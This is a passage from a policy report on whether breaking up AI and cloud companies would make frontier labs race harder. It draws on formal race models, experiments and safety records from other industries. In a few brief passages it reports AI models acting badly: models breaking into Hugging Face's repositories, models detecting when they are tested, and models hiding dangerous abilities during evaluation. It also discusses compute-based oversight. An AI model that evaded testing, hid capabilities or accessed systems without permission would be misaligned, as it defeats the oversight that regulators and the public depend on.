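The evidence on commercial pressure is mixed. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but OpenAI was the first to turn it into a successful product. Google's search engine was so profitable that the company didn't need to hurry. After ChatGPT appeared, Google merged its two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, and began holding back research papers until it had turned the work into products, so its advertising profits no longer seem to relieve the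 pressure to move quickly.

Labs that are already independent are also expanding quickly. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. A spun-off DeepMind would probably slow down for a year or two while it looked for money and chips. If it survived, it would have at least as much reason as Anthropic and OpenAI to pursue revenue.

Google might also build a replacement for DeepMind. It would still have most of its chips, and Search and its other products would still need models. It could buy them from DeepMind, but it ran two AI labs until 2023 and could hire people to start another. The split would then have added a competitor in frontier AI. Ramzanali's bill would not entirely prevent this, because it exempts AI for a cloud company's own operations.

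Splitting DeepMind from Google could therefore leave one fewer frontier lab, the same number or one more. There would be one fewer if DeepMind could not pay for its compute. The number would stay the same if DeepMind had a long lease on Google's TPUs and Google were banned from starting a new frontier lab. If DeepMind had the lease but Google were not banned, both could be training frontier models within a few years.

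## Estimating whether more competitors would race harder

A new frontier lab could cause accidents of its own, and it could also make the existing labs less careful. Economists have built formal models of AI races to estimate this second effect. In most of these models, labs are less cautious when they have more rivals, but how much less depends heavily on what the labs know about each other and how much a head start is worth.

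### The original race model

Much of this work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled several teams competing to build a powerful AI first. Each team has a random skill level and chooses a safety level, both between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its skill level minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI avoids disaster equals the winner's safety level.

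Suppose the teams know each other's skill and think losing is as bad as a disaster. If the best team has a skill of 0.8 and the next best has 0.6, the best team can be sure of winning only if its safety level is no higher than 0.2. Above that, its rival could overtake it by cutting safety to almost nothing. The leader's safety level therefore equals its lead, and the chance of disaster in this example is 80 per cent.

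Extra teams make the race closer. With $n$ teams, the average gap between the best two is $1/(n+1)$, so the average chance of disaster is $n/(n+1)$. That is 67 per cent with two teams, 75 per cent with three and 83 per cent with five. If the teams were less hostile and minded losing only half as much, the leader could maintain twice as much safety with the same lead.

The model assumes that a winner who does no safety work causes a disaster, so these percentages are not forecasts. Each team also chooses only once and cannot respond when another slows down.

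### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each split a limited budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety delays AGI but makes it less likely to cause a catastrophe.

They find that dividing the industry's fixed resources among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. A company that spends an extra month on testing only delays its reward if it has no rivals, but may lose the reward altogether if it has some.

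Companies expect to gain from achieving AGI as long as there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that number, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda's explanation, quoted by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), is that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

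A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose winning is worth 200 to a company and a catastrophe costs every company 100, in billions of dollars. Four companies are already racing, with a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a fifth would raise that to 51 per cent. If the fifth company stays out, it expects to lose 50. If it joins and has an equal chance of winning, it can expect

$$0.49\times\frac{200}{5}-0.51\times100=-31.4$$

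It joins because losing 31.4 is better than losing 50, although it would rather that nobody raced at all.

The critical number also determines how giving each company more resources affects safety. More resources always bring AGI closer. They also make it less likely to be catastrophic if there are fewer companies than the critical number, but more likely to be catastrophic if there are more. This is plausibly because a company with something to gain from AGI spends part of any extra money on safety to protect that gain, while a company that is racing only because the others are has less to protect.

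Cheaper compute could therefore make a small industry safer and a crowded one more dangerous. A regulator cannot look up which case applies to the real industry, because that depends on the size of the prize and the chance of catastrophe, and experts disagree widely about both.

Dziuda concludes that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support the ones that remain. This is nearly the opposite of what competition authorities normally do, and it gives no weight to the danger that one company might become too powerful. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find, however, that one kind of newcomer, a public project that put safety before speed, could lower the risk and encourage private companies to be more careful.

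### The price of a month's delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much safety a lab would have to gain before it agreed to reach AI that outperforms human experts in every field a month later. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and that milestone. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to use to make its models more capable. Moving more slowly gives safety research more time to reduce the danger of later models. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all of them.

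The condition uses six quantities:

- $N$ is the number of labs.
- $r$ is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a lab values a reward that comes a month later.
- $\Pi$ is the prize for becoming the commercial leader.
- $B$ is what each lab is worth if there is no catastrophe, even if it does not win the prize.
- $\kappa$ is the value of a head start. Each month's lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival by $e^{\kappa}$.
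- $V$ is the reduction in danger per month of delay when all the labs slow down together.

Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, $H$, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is $e^{-H}$. Reducing $H$ by 0.01 therefore raises every lab's expected reward by about 1 per cent.

Suppose the labs are level and one of them considers arriving a month later. It is responsible for only $1/N$ of the danger, so its delay reduces the total by $V/N$. In return, it loses $r$ by waiting for its reward. It also becomes less likely to win the prize. Its chance was $1/N$, and a month's delay reduces that by about $\kappa(N-1)/N^2$. As a proportion of everything the lab expects to receive, $B+\Pi/N$, the loss is

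$$\frac{\kappa(N-1)\Pi/N^2}{B+\Pi/N}=\frac{\kappa(N-1)\Pi}{N(\Pi+NB)}$$

The lab accepts the delay if $V/N$ is at least as large as the two losses together. Multiplying everything by $N$ gives

$$V\ge Nr+\frac{\kappa(N-1)\Pi}{\Pi+NB}$$

Gan calls the right-hand side the lab's hurdle. He sets $r$ at 0.25 per cent a month, $\kappa$ at 7.5 per cent a month and the prize at three times $B$. For three labs, the hurdle is

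$$3(0.25)+\frac{7.5\times2\times3}{3+3}=0.75+7.5=8.25\text{ per cent a month}$$

| Labs | $Nr$ | Part due to the prize | Hurdle per month | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 1.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

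If one rule set the same pace for every lab, the hurdle would be only $r$, or 0.25 per cent. The labs would arrive together, so no lab would lose the prize by waiting, and the pace would reflect the whole danger. The period would last 69 months, with a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe.

All of these probabilities depend on scenario inputs. Gan took the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that three racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research, and set $\kappa$ to match. The row for three labs is therefore his starting point, and the other two rows show how the results change with the number of labs. When he starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, a common rule reduces it to 3.8 per cent, a much smaller gain in absolute terms.

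The outcome also depends on how much a head start matters. At Gan's value of $\kappa$, a lab a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning the prize. With three labs, halving $\kappa$ lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent, and doubling it raises the chance to 81 per cent.

**When each lab brings its own danger.** The table assumes that adding a lab does not add danger unless it changes how fast the labs go. With four labs, each accounts for a quarter of the total, while with two, each accounts for half. Gan also tries the opposite assumption, that each lab's research is equally dangerous however many others there are. If each lab always carries the danger it had in the three-lab case, the condition becomes

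$$V\ge3r+3\kappa\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\frac{\Pi}{\Pi+NB}$$

With the same inputs, the hurdle is 7.5 per cent for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Beyond three labs, adding more makes each one slightly more willing to wait, because its chance of winning shrinks while its own research remains just as dangerous to it. Each lab may therefore do less research as competitors join. Total danger still rises with each added lab in Gan's calculations, which cover one to five labs, because more labs are doing dangerous research.

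Gan also considers what would happen if every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, so moving faster would not help a lab win the prize. Each lab's research would also advance all the labs together, so each would weigh the full danger against the losses from delay. The hurdle would fall to $r$, as it would under a common rule.

That result is elegant but hard to use. Labs would have an incentive to withhold their best findings, and even a short delay in publishing would restore part of the head start. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals and criminals, who could read the same findings.

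Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect that if one company convincingly committed to moving cautiously, its competitors would slow down too. Gan's model supports this only in part. If one of three labs adopts the pace of the common rule, the other two cut the share of compute they use for capability research from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, but this drop is only about a quarter of what binding all three labs would achieve. For the same reason, a voluntary safety accord that does not limit speed, like the one six companies signed at the White House in September 2026, does not lower the hurdle in his model.

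### When rivals slow down together

Each lab in Gan's model chooses one pace and sticks to it, whereas real labs can watch their competitors and adjust. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when an interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and disaster is possible whenever the leading company's capabilities are ahead of that knowledge. The companies can race at full speed or pace themselves to keep their capabilities level with safety knowledge.

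Suppose a month of racing raises a company's own profit by 2 per cent and lowers its rival's by 1 per cent, and safety knowledge advances half as fast as a racing company. If both companies race instead of pacing themselves, each makes an extra half-month of progress every month. Each company's profit rises by 1 per cent from its own extra progress and falls by 0.5 per cent from its rival's, a net gain of 0.5 per cent. If only one company slows down, it gives up the 1 per cent from its own extra progress.

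| Monthly risk of disaster while ahead of safety | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | The companies race, because the extra profit outweighs the risk |
| 0.5% to 1% | They may race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects the other to do |
| Above 1% | Permanent racing breaks down, because the leader gains by slowing down even if its rival does not |

The table assumes that the risk is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. Greater danger makes restraint easier here because the companies have more to lose. Faster safety research and more patient investors also help. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a company that can build a large lead before anyone notices has more reason to break an understanding to go slowly.

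This model has only two companies, so it cannot directly show how adding a third would affect the race. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models any number of companies. They can stop but not restart, and each sees at once when another stops. Under these assumptions, they all stop by the point where a further advance would increase profit proportionally no more than it would increase the risk of disaster. A company that is the only one still going at that point has no reason to continue. If two are still going, each can therefore stop safely, knowing the other will then stop too, and the same reasoning extends to any number of companies.

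That reasoning fails when information is slow or unreliable, and the companies may then race until a disaster happens. They may also do so if each doubts that the other is rational enough to stop. Faster detection usually helps, but it can tempt each company to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before it stops too.

More competitors could make this kind of trust harder to sustain. Suppose each rival independently has a 10 per cent chance of never stopping. With four rivals instead of one, the chance that at least one never stops rises from 10 per cent to $1-0.9^4$, or 34 per cent. This calculation extends Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, which covers trust between only two companies.

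Together, their two papers suggest that the number of labs may matter less than whether labs can verify what the others are doing. A remedy that added a lab and also required all labs to disclose large training runs could make the industry more restrained. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that information could do harm, because teams took more risks when they knew each other's skill. The two findings are compatible, since a lab has reason to hurry if it learns that a rival is close behind, but has reason to stop if it learns that the rival has stopped.

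### Competition to avoid ordinary failures

Competition can also make companies more careful. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) studies one company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and can take business from the others.

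Each business therefore generally spends more on safety than it would if they all cooperated to maximise their joint profit. Some of that spending only attracts customers from rival businesses, so it is wasted from the industry's point of view, but it still gives the public safer chatbots.

But adding businesses does not always increase safety. Each new competitor reduces the others' profits, which gives them less reason to invest in safety. Total safety spending can fall as the first few businesses join and rise only when there are many, because the model supplier then spends more on safety work that benefits so many customers. Even so, the supplier may spend too little, since it cannot charge for the full benefit.

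Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. His argument depends on the careless business suffering for its own mistakes, whereas in the race models everyone suffers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the related point that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. Narechania and Sitaraman's hope that competition will produce less biased and more private AI products is therefore reasonable, but it gives little indication of whether competition will prevent a loss of control.

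### Experiments with people and language models

Evidence from other industries can test some of these predictions, and researchers have also tried to recreate an AI race in an experiment. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs.

Each player ran an imaginary company and repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved the company forward one step and an unsafe one moved it 1.5 steps, with a higher immediate payment. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The company in front won 100 points but might lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of its choices that had been unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or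 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent made about as many unsafe choices as people facing 60 per cent, and participants' general willingness to take risks did not predict how they played. People in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, did choose unsafe development more often.

The finding in the paper's title came from a further search through the data. Players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, but the evidence is weak. The result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis ($p=0.048$) and not significant in another ($p=0.113$). It also applied mainly when both players had just made a safe choice. The rival's last move predicted unsafe choices much better than being behind did. In the simpler versions of the analysis, an unsafe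 choice by one player more than doubled the odds that the other would choose unsafe development in the next round.

This copying fits Fudenberg and Koh's account, in which companies restrain themselves only while their rivals do. But the experiment always had two players, so it did not test whether more competitors race harder. Each player also risked only its own winnings, while a real catastrophe would affect everyone.

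In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds of two-player races, the share of unsafe choices among seven models ranged from 17 per cent (GPT-5-nano) to 83 per cent (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite). People averaged 56 per cent. Two small OpenAI models also played 180 races in larger groups, making 6,120 decisions.

| Players | Unsafe choices by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices by GPT-5.4-nano |
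|---|---|---|
| Three | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| Four | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| Five | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of players. This is not good evidence against the race models, because the payments and the length of the instructions also changed with group size.

Falling behind had no consistent effect on the language models. With ordinary instructions, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading or tied for the lead. When the instructions described a company head who liked taking risks, the pattern reversed, and it chose unsafe development 50 per cent of the time when last and 63 per cent when in the lead. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal occurred partly because unsafe choices put a company in the lead. Position made hardly any difference for GPT-5.4-nano.

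Language models may also not understand the game well. When the researchers tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. The experiments are better evidence of the problems with simulating AI races than of how AI companies behave.

### Matching the models to the remedies

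Whether a model applies to a remedy depends mostly on how the remedy changes the total supply of compute and the number of labs sharing it.

| What changes | Example | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| More labs share the same compute | DeepMind leaves Google, and Google uses some of its chips to start another lab | More spending on speed and less on safety (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues) |
| A new lab brings additional compute | A newcomer builds data centres with chips that nobody would otherwise have made | A higher hurdle for every lab if total danger depends only on pace, or more labs adding danger if each brings its own (Gan) |
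| The same labs each get more compute | Cheaper chips, or contracts that let labs use more suppliers | Faster progress, which is safer only below the critical number of companies (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues) |
| The same labs have different owners | Amazon sells its cloud | No effect from the number of labs, but their incentives may change |

A break-up that creates another lab divides a fixed stock of compute, so Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's model fits this remedy best. Reserving a tenth of Nvidia's chips for one newcomer would have a similar effect while TSMC's factories are at full capacity, because those chips would otherwise go to other customers. Gan's table would overstate the effect of either remedy on speed, because Gan assumes that labs keep all their compute when another one joins.

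Selling a cloud business adds an owner of compute but no lab. Neither Gan's model nor the one by Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues includes compute owners separately from labs, so their predictions about extra labs do not apply to such a sale. Spinning off a lab may also leave the number of labs unchanged, but it could still change the quantities in Gan's formula.

Take DeepMind as one of three level labs. In Gan's formula, $B$ is what a lab would lose in a catastrophe apart from its chance of the prize. For Google, that arguably includes its search and advertising businesses. If a spin-off halved $B$ for DeepMind and nothing else changed, DeepMind's hurdle would be

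$$0.75+\frac{7.5\times2\times6}{6+3}=10.75\text{ per cent a month}$$

That is slightly higher than the hurdle with a fourth lab. Tight finances could have a similar effect. If DeepMind kept its original $B$ but discounted the future at 1 per cent a month instead of 0.25 per cent, its hurdle would be 10.5 per cent. Shareholders who owned both Google and DeepMind would still want to protect both companies, but DeepMind's managers would be responsible only for DeepMind. A forecast based only on the number of labs would miss these effects.

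Cloud switching rules mostly don't affect the frontier labs, but rules that made it easier for businesses to change AI models could affect the race by changing $\kappa$. Easier switching could lower $\kappa$, because a head start is worth less if customers can easily move to a better model released later. In Gan's scenario, halving $\kappa$ reduces the chance of catastrophe slightly more than going from three labs to two. However, easier switching could also raise $\kappa$, because a lab that fell a few months behind might lose its customers before it could catch up.

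## Checking the prediction against break-ups and competition in other industries

The race models and experiments depend on payoffs that their designers chose. Records from other industries show what happened when governments broke up large companies or exposed them to competition. None of these industries closely resembles frontier AI, but the records can help test two parts of the forecast: whether break-ups speed up innovation and whether competition makes companies less careful.

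### Break-ups and innovation

For most of the twentieth century, AT&T's Bell System dominated American telephone service. It owned most local networks, the main long-distance network, the equipment maker Western Electric and the research laboratory Bell Labs. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The 1956 settlement, a consent decree, let AT&T keep Western Electric but required it to license its 7,820 existing patents for free and stay out of other industries.

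Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, counted how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's, and compared this with citations of similar patents Bell did not own. Over five years, the decree raised citations by 17 per cent. The increase was 32 per cent among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6 per cent among large, old companies.

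None of the gain was in telephone equipment, the market the lawsuit was about. Bell's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones, so a competitor could use Bell's inventions but had few customers. The published version, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020), confirms that the increase lasted and occurred only outside telecommunications.

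Forcing Nvidia to open CUDA, its chip-programming software, should work better than this, because Nvidia does not own the big cloud companies that buy its chips. They could switch to a rival as soon as the rival's chips ran their customers' programs well. Engineers might also need training. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (*Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*) found that transistors spread much faster after AT&T began licensing its transistor patents in 1952, and that AT&T's classes for other companies' inventors were an important reason.

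The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974, and this time the company agreed to a break-up. In January 1984 its local networks became seven independent "Baby Bells", which had to connect every long-distance company on equal terms and could not make equipment. The remedy combined structural separation with a neutrality rule, as Ramzanali's bill would for the cloud.

*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compared patents in technologies where Bell had been active with patents in closely related technologies where it had not. The two groups followed similar trends until the settlement. From 1982 to 1990, American inventors filed 19 per cent more patents a year in Bell's technologies than the comparison predicts (95 per cent confidence interval: 7 to 31 per cent). About half of the increase came from companies that already had patents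 in the same narrow field, and 37 per cent from companies with no earlier patents. The paper also found a similar increase, 15 per cent, in oil technologies after the 1911 break-up of Standard Oil.

Bell's own research shrank. Watzinger and Schnitzer used the patent records of IBM, Kodak and General Electric to estimate how many patents Bell would have filed without the break-up. Bell's successors filed 107 fewer a year than that estimate, a drop equal to 24 per cent of Bell's earlier average. But a similar comparison found that they filed about 16 more highly cited patents a year. The estimated drop may be too high because IBM makes up half of the comparison, and the government dropped its antitrust case against IBM on the day it announced the AT&T settlement. That could have encouraged IBM to patent more.

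These results support the case for separation when one company controls something essential to its competitors. Separation might have a smaller effect in AI. Bell had over 85 per cent of local telephone service, while the three hyperscalers together have 61 per cent of cloud revenue. It was also much easier to start making telephones than to start a frontier lab. The number of American companies making telephone and telegraph equipment rose from 259 to 403 in five years.

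Faster invention benefited telephone customers, but in AI it could include faster progress towards dangerous capabilities. Patent counts cannot show how a break-up would divide research between making models more capable and making them safer. They support the prediction that a successful break-up would speed up invention across the industry, even if the company that was split up invented less.

### Nuclear plants under new owners

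The best-known study of separation and safety concerns American nuclear power. Utilities used to own the reactors, and regulators set electricity prices to cover the utilities' costs. Starting in the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies that charged market prices for electricity. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would spend too little on safety.

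*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares changes at the plants that utilities sold with changes at those they kept. Fires, serious enforcement actions, workers' exposure to radiation and malfunctions that caused unplanned power changes all fell at the sold plants relative to the others. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The sold plants also produced about 10 per cent more electricity, according to *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram).

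Hausman suggests that the two improvements had the same cause. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so at market prices every day of operation was very profitable. A safety problem that shut down the plant cost its owner those profits as well as the repair bill. Under the old system, the utility had less to lose from a shutdown.

The improvement may be smaller than Hausman thought. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of emergency shutdowns after correcting what they saw as problems with the data and methods. The effect became much smaller, and was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a response, but the gain remains in doubt. Neither side found that the sales had made the plants less safe.

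Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, found that the effects of restructuring on the reliability of nuclear plants varied widely around the world, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada. Reliability differs from safety, but the two should usually improve together if Hausman's explanation is right.

The study also provides little evidence about the effects of adding competitors. Most utilities had owned only one or two reactors, and the sales brought many reactors under the same owners. Davis and Wolfram report that the three largest companies came to control more than a third of American nuclear capacity. Safety might have improved because the new owners had more experience rather than because they faced more competition. The nuclear sales are therefore a better guide to what would happen if a specialist company took over a hyperscaler's data centres than to the effects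 of a new frontier lab.

The study also cannot measure the risk of a meltdown. Suppose the sales had raised each reactor's annual chance of a meltdown from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Fifty reactors running for ten years would still have a $0.999^{500}$ chance, or 61 per cent, of avoiding one. A tenfold increase in the most important risk could easily go unnoticed while small faults became less common. An AI regulator that counted only minor incidents could likewise miss a rise in the risk of a disaster.

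### The Hatfield crash

In the 1990s Britain split its railway between Railtrack, which owned the tracks and paid contractors to maintain them, and other companies, which ran the trains. On 17 October 2000 an express train derailed near Hatfield, north of London, killing four people.

A rail had broken because it was full of fatigue cracks. Engineering X's *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield rail crash* quotes the official findings, which blamed the contractor, Balfour Beatty, for failing to manage the rail's inspection and maintenance effectively, and also criticised Railtrack's management of the contractor. HSE's *Recommendations by the Hatfield Investigation Board*, an interim statement by Britain's safety regulator, included responsibility for managing and maintaining the line among the issues behind the crash.

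People in the industry knew that the rail was in poor condition. BreakingNews.ie reported that its replacement had been proposed and that it had been visually inspected in the week before the crash. Railtrack also used ultrasonic tests, but these had apparently not been developed for cracks of this kind. Separate companies owned the track, maintained it and ran trains on it. Each had part of the responsibility, and the rail stayed in use.

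The main failure was between Railtrack and its contractor, so Hatfield is weaker evidence against separating tracks from trains than people sometimes suggest. It is also a single crash, and train accidents in Britain became rarer in the years after privatisation. But Network Rail, which replaced Railtrack, did respond to the crash by taking maintenance back from the contractors.

Splitting a cloud company from an AI lab could create a similar gap. The cloud company might see a training run behaving oddly and assume the lab was dealing with it, while the lab assumed the cloud company would stop anything dangerous. Even if the two companies were allowed to share warnings, their contract would need to specify who must act on a warning and how quickly.

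### Competition among vehicle inspectors

The clearest evidence that competition can reduce safety comes from garages that test cars for pollution. Drivers want their cars to pass, and a garage that fails too many will lose customers.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and differences between the cars were very unlikely to explain this. Competition had a stronger effect on the results that were easiest to manipulate. New garages were the most lenient, presumably because they had few regular customers.

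However, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) point out in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* that one more competitor within 0.2 miles raised the New York pass rate by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. They argue that New York already had so many garages that another could hardly worsen the problem.

Barahona and colleagues could test this idea in Chile because the government decides how many companies may inspect cars in each area, and about half of the areas had only one. They used 15 million inspections of older vehicles to compare results before and after the government let in another company. Pass rates at the existing stations rose by nearly 10 percentage points. For the pollution test alone, the pass rate rose from 90 to about 95 per cent, so stations rejected about half as many cars. Local air pollution rose by about 20 per cent. The effect was largest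 where a monopoly gained its first competitor.

Stations also passed more cars on the safety test, which covers faults such as bad brakes, but Barahona and colleagues found no increase in road accidents. They suggest that drivers learned about the faults anyway and repaired them later or drove more carefully. Drivers have good reason to fix their own brakes, but less reason to reduce their exhaust pollution, because other people breathe most of it.

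AI labs are more like the drivers, and the garages are more like the companies that test labs' models or the cloud companies that check whether their customers are dangerous. If labs could choose among several testers, a strict one would lose business. Selling the hyperscalers' clouds could have a similar effect on customer checks if it left more cloud companies competing for the same labs. Barahona and colleagues suggest having a single company do all the testing in each area, or assigning each driver to a garage. A regulator could likewise choose which organisation tests each model.

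Carmakers have also cheated on pollution tests. Volkswagen installed software that guessed when a car was being tested and changed how it ran. According to Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*, researchers who analysed cars' actual emissions found more cheating where competition was fiercer. The result is relevant to AI because some models can also detect when they are being tested.

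### Profits and safety at airlines and banks

Competition can affect safety indirectly by reducing profits. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin in the previous year, allowing for differences such as flight length and the risks of flying in Alaska.

Rose found that less profitable airlines had more accidents. An airline with a margin 7.6 percentage points higher could expect 7.4 per cent fewer accidents, or 3.17 instead of 3.42 per million departures at the rates of the early 1980s. The basic estimate is only marginally significant, but the relationship was stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself over time. That makes it less likely that good management explains both the higher profits and the lower accident rates.

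The relationship was clearest at the smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect on accidents at the largest ones. She suggests that large airlines may have found it easier to borrow, or that the Federal Aviation Administration may have supervised them more closely. She also found no increase in accident risk after the government stopped controlling routes and fares in 1978. Later research is less consistent. According to a summary from Brigham Young University, some studies found that safety got worse as profits rose.

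Rose's result is most relevant to a lab that has just left a rich parent company. An independent DeepMind would be large, but it could be short of money, like a struggling small airline, and no regulator equivalent to the FAA would oversee it.

Economists disagree about whether competition makes banks riskier. Michael Keeley argued in 1990 that new competitors had made American banks less valuable, and that banks with less to lose took greater risks. John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló replied in 2005 that banks with little competition charge higher interest rates, which can push borrowers into riskier projects and lead to more bad loans. Later studies have found some support for both views.

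Only Keeley's argument applies easily to AI, since expensive AI does not make a lab's customers dangerous the way expensive loans can make borrowers dangerous. Keeley's argument also matches Gan's formula, in which a lab with less to lose accepts more danger. Banking resembles the race models in another way, because one bank's failure can cause others to fail. Governments deal with that risk mainly by making banks hold enough capital and supervising them closely.

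### Conditions for safe competition

Four conditions help to explain why competition was safer in some of these cases than in others.

| Case | Regulator able to stop unsafe work | Clear liability | Failures easy to see | Owner bears the loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | Yes | Yes, but capped | Yes, for ordinary faults | Yes, for ordinary faults | No worse, perhaps safer |
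| US airlines after 1978 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No rise in accident risk |
| Track at Hatfield | Yes | Split between companies | Partly | Partly | A rail in poor condition stayed in use |
| Pollution tests in Chile | Yes | Hard to trace the harm | No | No | More false passes and dirtier air |
| Frontier AI | Only in part | Unsettled | Some | Only for ordinary failures | Unknown |

Hausman thinks her result depended on a regulator that could shut down an unsafe plant. But a regulator alone is not enough. Britain's railways had one, and Chile inspected its testing stations intensively and could revoke their right to operate.

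Frontier AI has much weaker supervision than nuclear power. In the United States, Representative Jayapal's plan for federal safety testing is not law. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission have a dangerous model withdrawn from the European market, but a lab could still train it and use it elsewhere.

**Clear liability.** The law limits what nuclear operators must pay after an accident. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) puts the amount plants had to have available at about $660 million, far less than a major disaster could cost. Hausman sees the limit as one reason profits alone will not make plants safe enough. Airlines have a milder version of the problem because, according to Stamolampros, they bear much less than an accident's full cost to society.

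AI labs have the same weak incentive even without a legal cap, because no company can pay out more than it owns. Courts have also barely begun to decide what labs owe for smaller harms. A remedy that splits a lab from its cloud should make clear which company is liable, or each could blame the other, as happened to some extent after the Hatfield rail crash. The courts later cut Balfour Beatty's £10 million fine to £7.5 million, according to the trade magazine Building.

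Some AI failures are as easy to see as a plane crash or a reactor that has stopped producing electricity, while others are as hard to notice as a garage passing a car that should have failed its emissions test. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's repositories in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face and the public found out. But a model that hides a dangerous ability during testing may cause no visible trouble until someone uses that ability. AI regulators also lack a long, consistent record of near misses like the one that let Hausman compare nuclear plants.

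Frontier AI differs most from nuclear power in how much of the loss from a safety failure falls on the owner. A nuclear company earned more by keeping its reactors running, which good maintenance helped it do, but a frontier lab can earn more by releasing a model early, and safety testing delays the release. The incentives are closer to those in nuclear power once a model is on sale, because the lab can then lose customers over ordinary failures.

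Even the encouraging cases are a limited guide to AI. Nuclear power and aviation had detailed safety rules before competition arrived, and their basic technology changed slowly enough for regulators to keep up. Competition between frontier labs began before such rules existed, and a new model can have abilities that nobody has tested for.

Accidents in these industries also usually didn't threaten every competitor. After a plane crash, other airlines kept flying and could even gain passengers. But an AI catastrophe caused by one careless lab could ruin the careful labs too.

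## Testing whether compute-based oversight works with more owners

Compute-based oversight relies on the tens of thousands of chips needed to train a frontier model. AI software itself is easy to copy and hide, so regulators can't locate every copy and order it shut down as they can with nuclear reactors. A competition remedy that adds chip owners might therefore weaken this oversight.

### Why regulators can supervise computing power

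*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes a detailed case for overseeing AI through computing power. Large clusters are easy to detect, since 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts. Chips are also easy to count. Whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it, which is nearly impossible with a published algorithm. And a few companies, including ASML, TSMC and the largest cloud providers, dominate several stages of supply.

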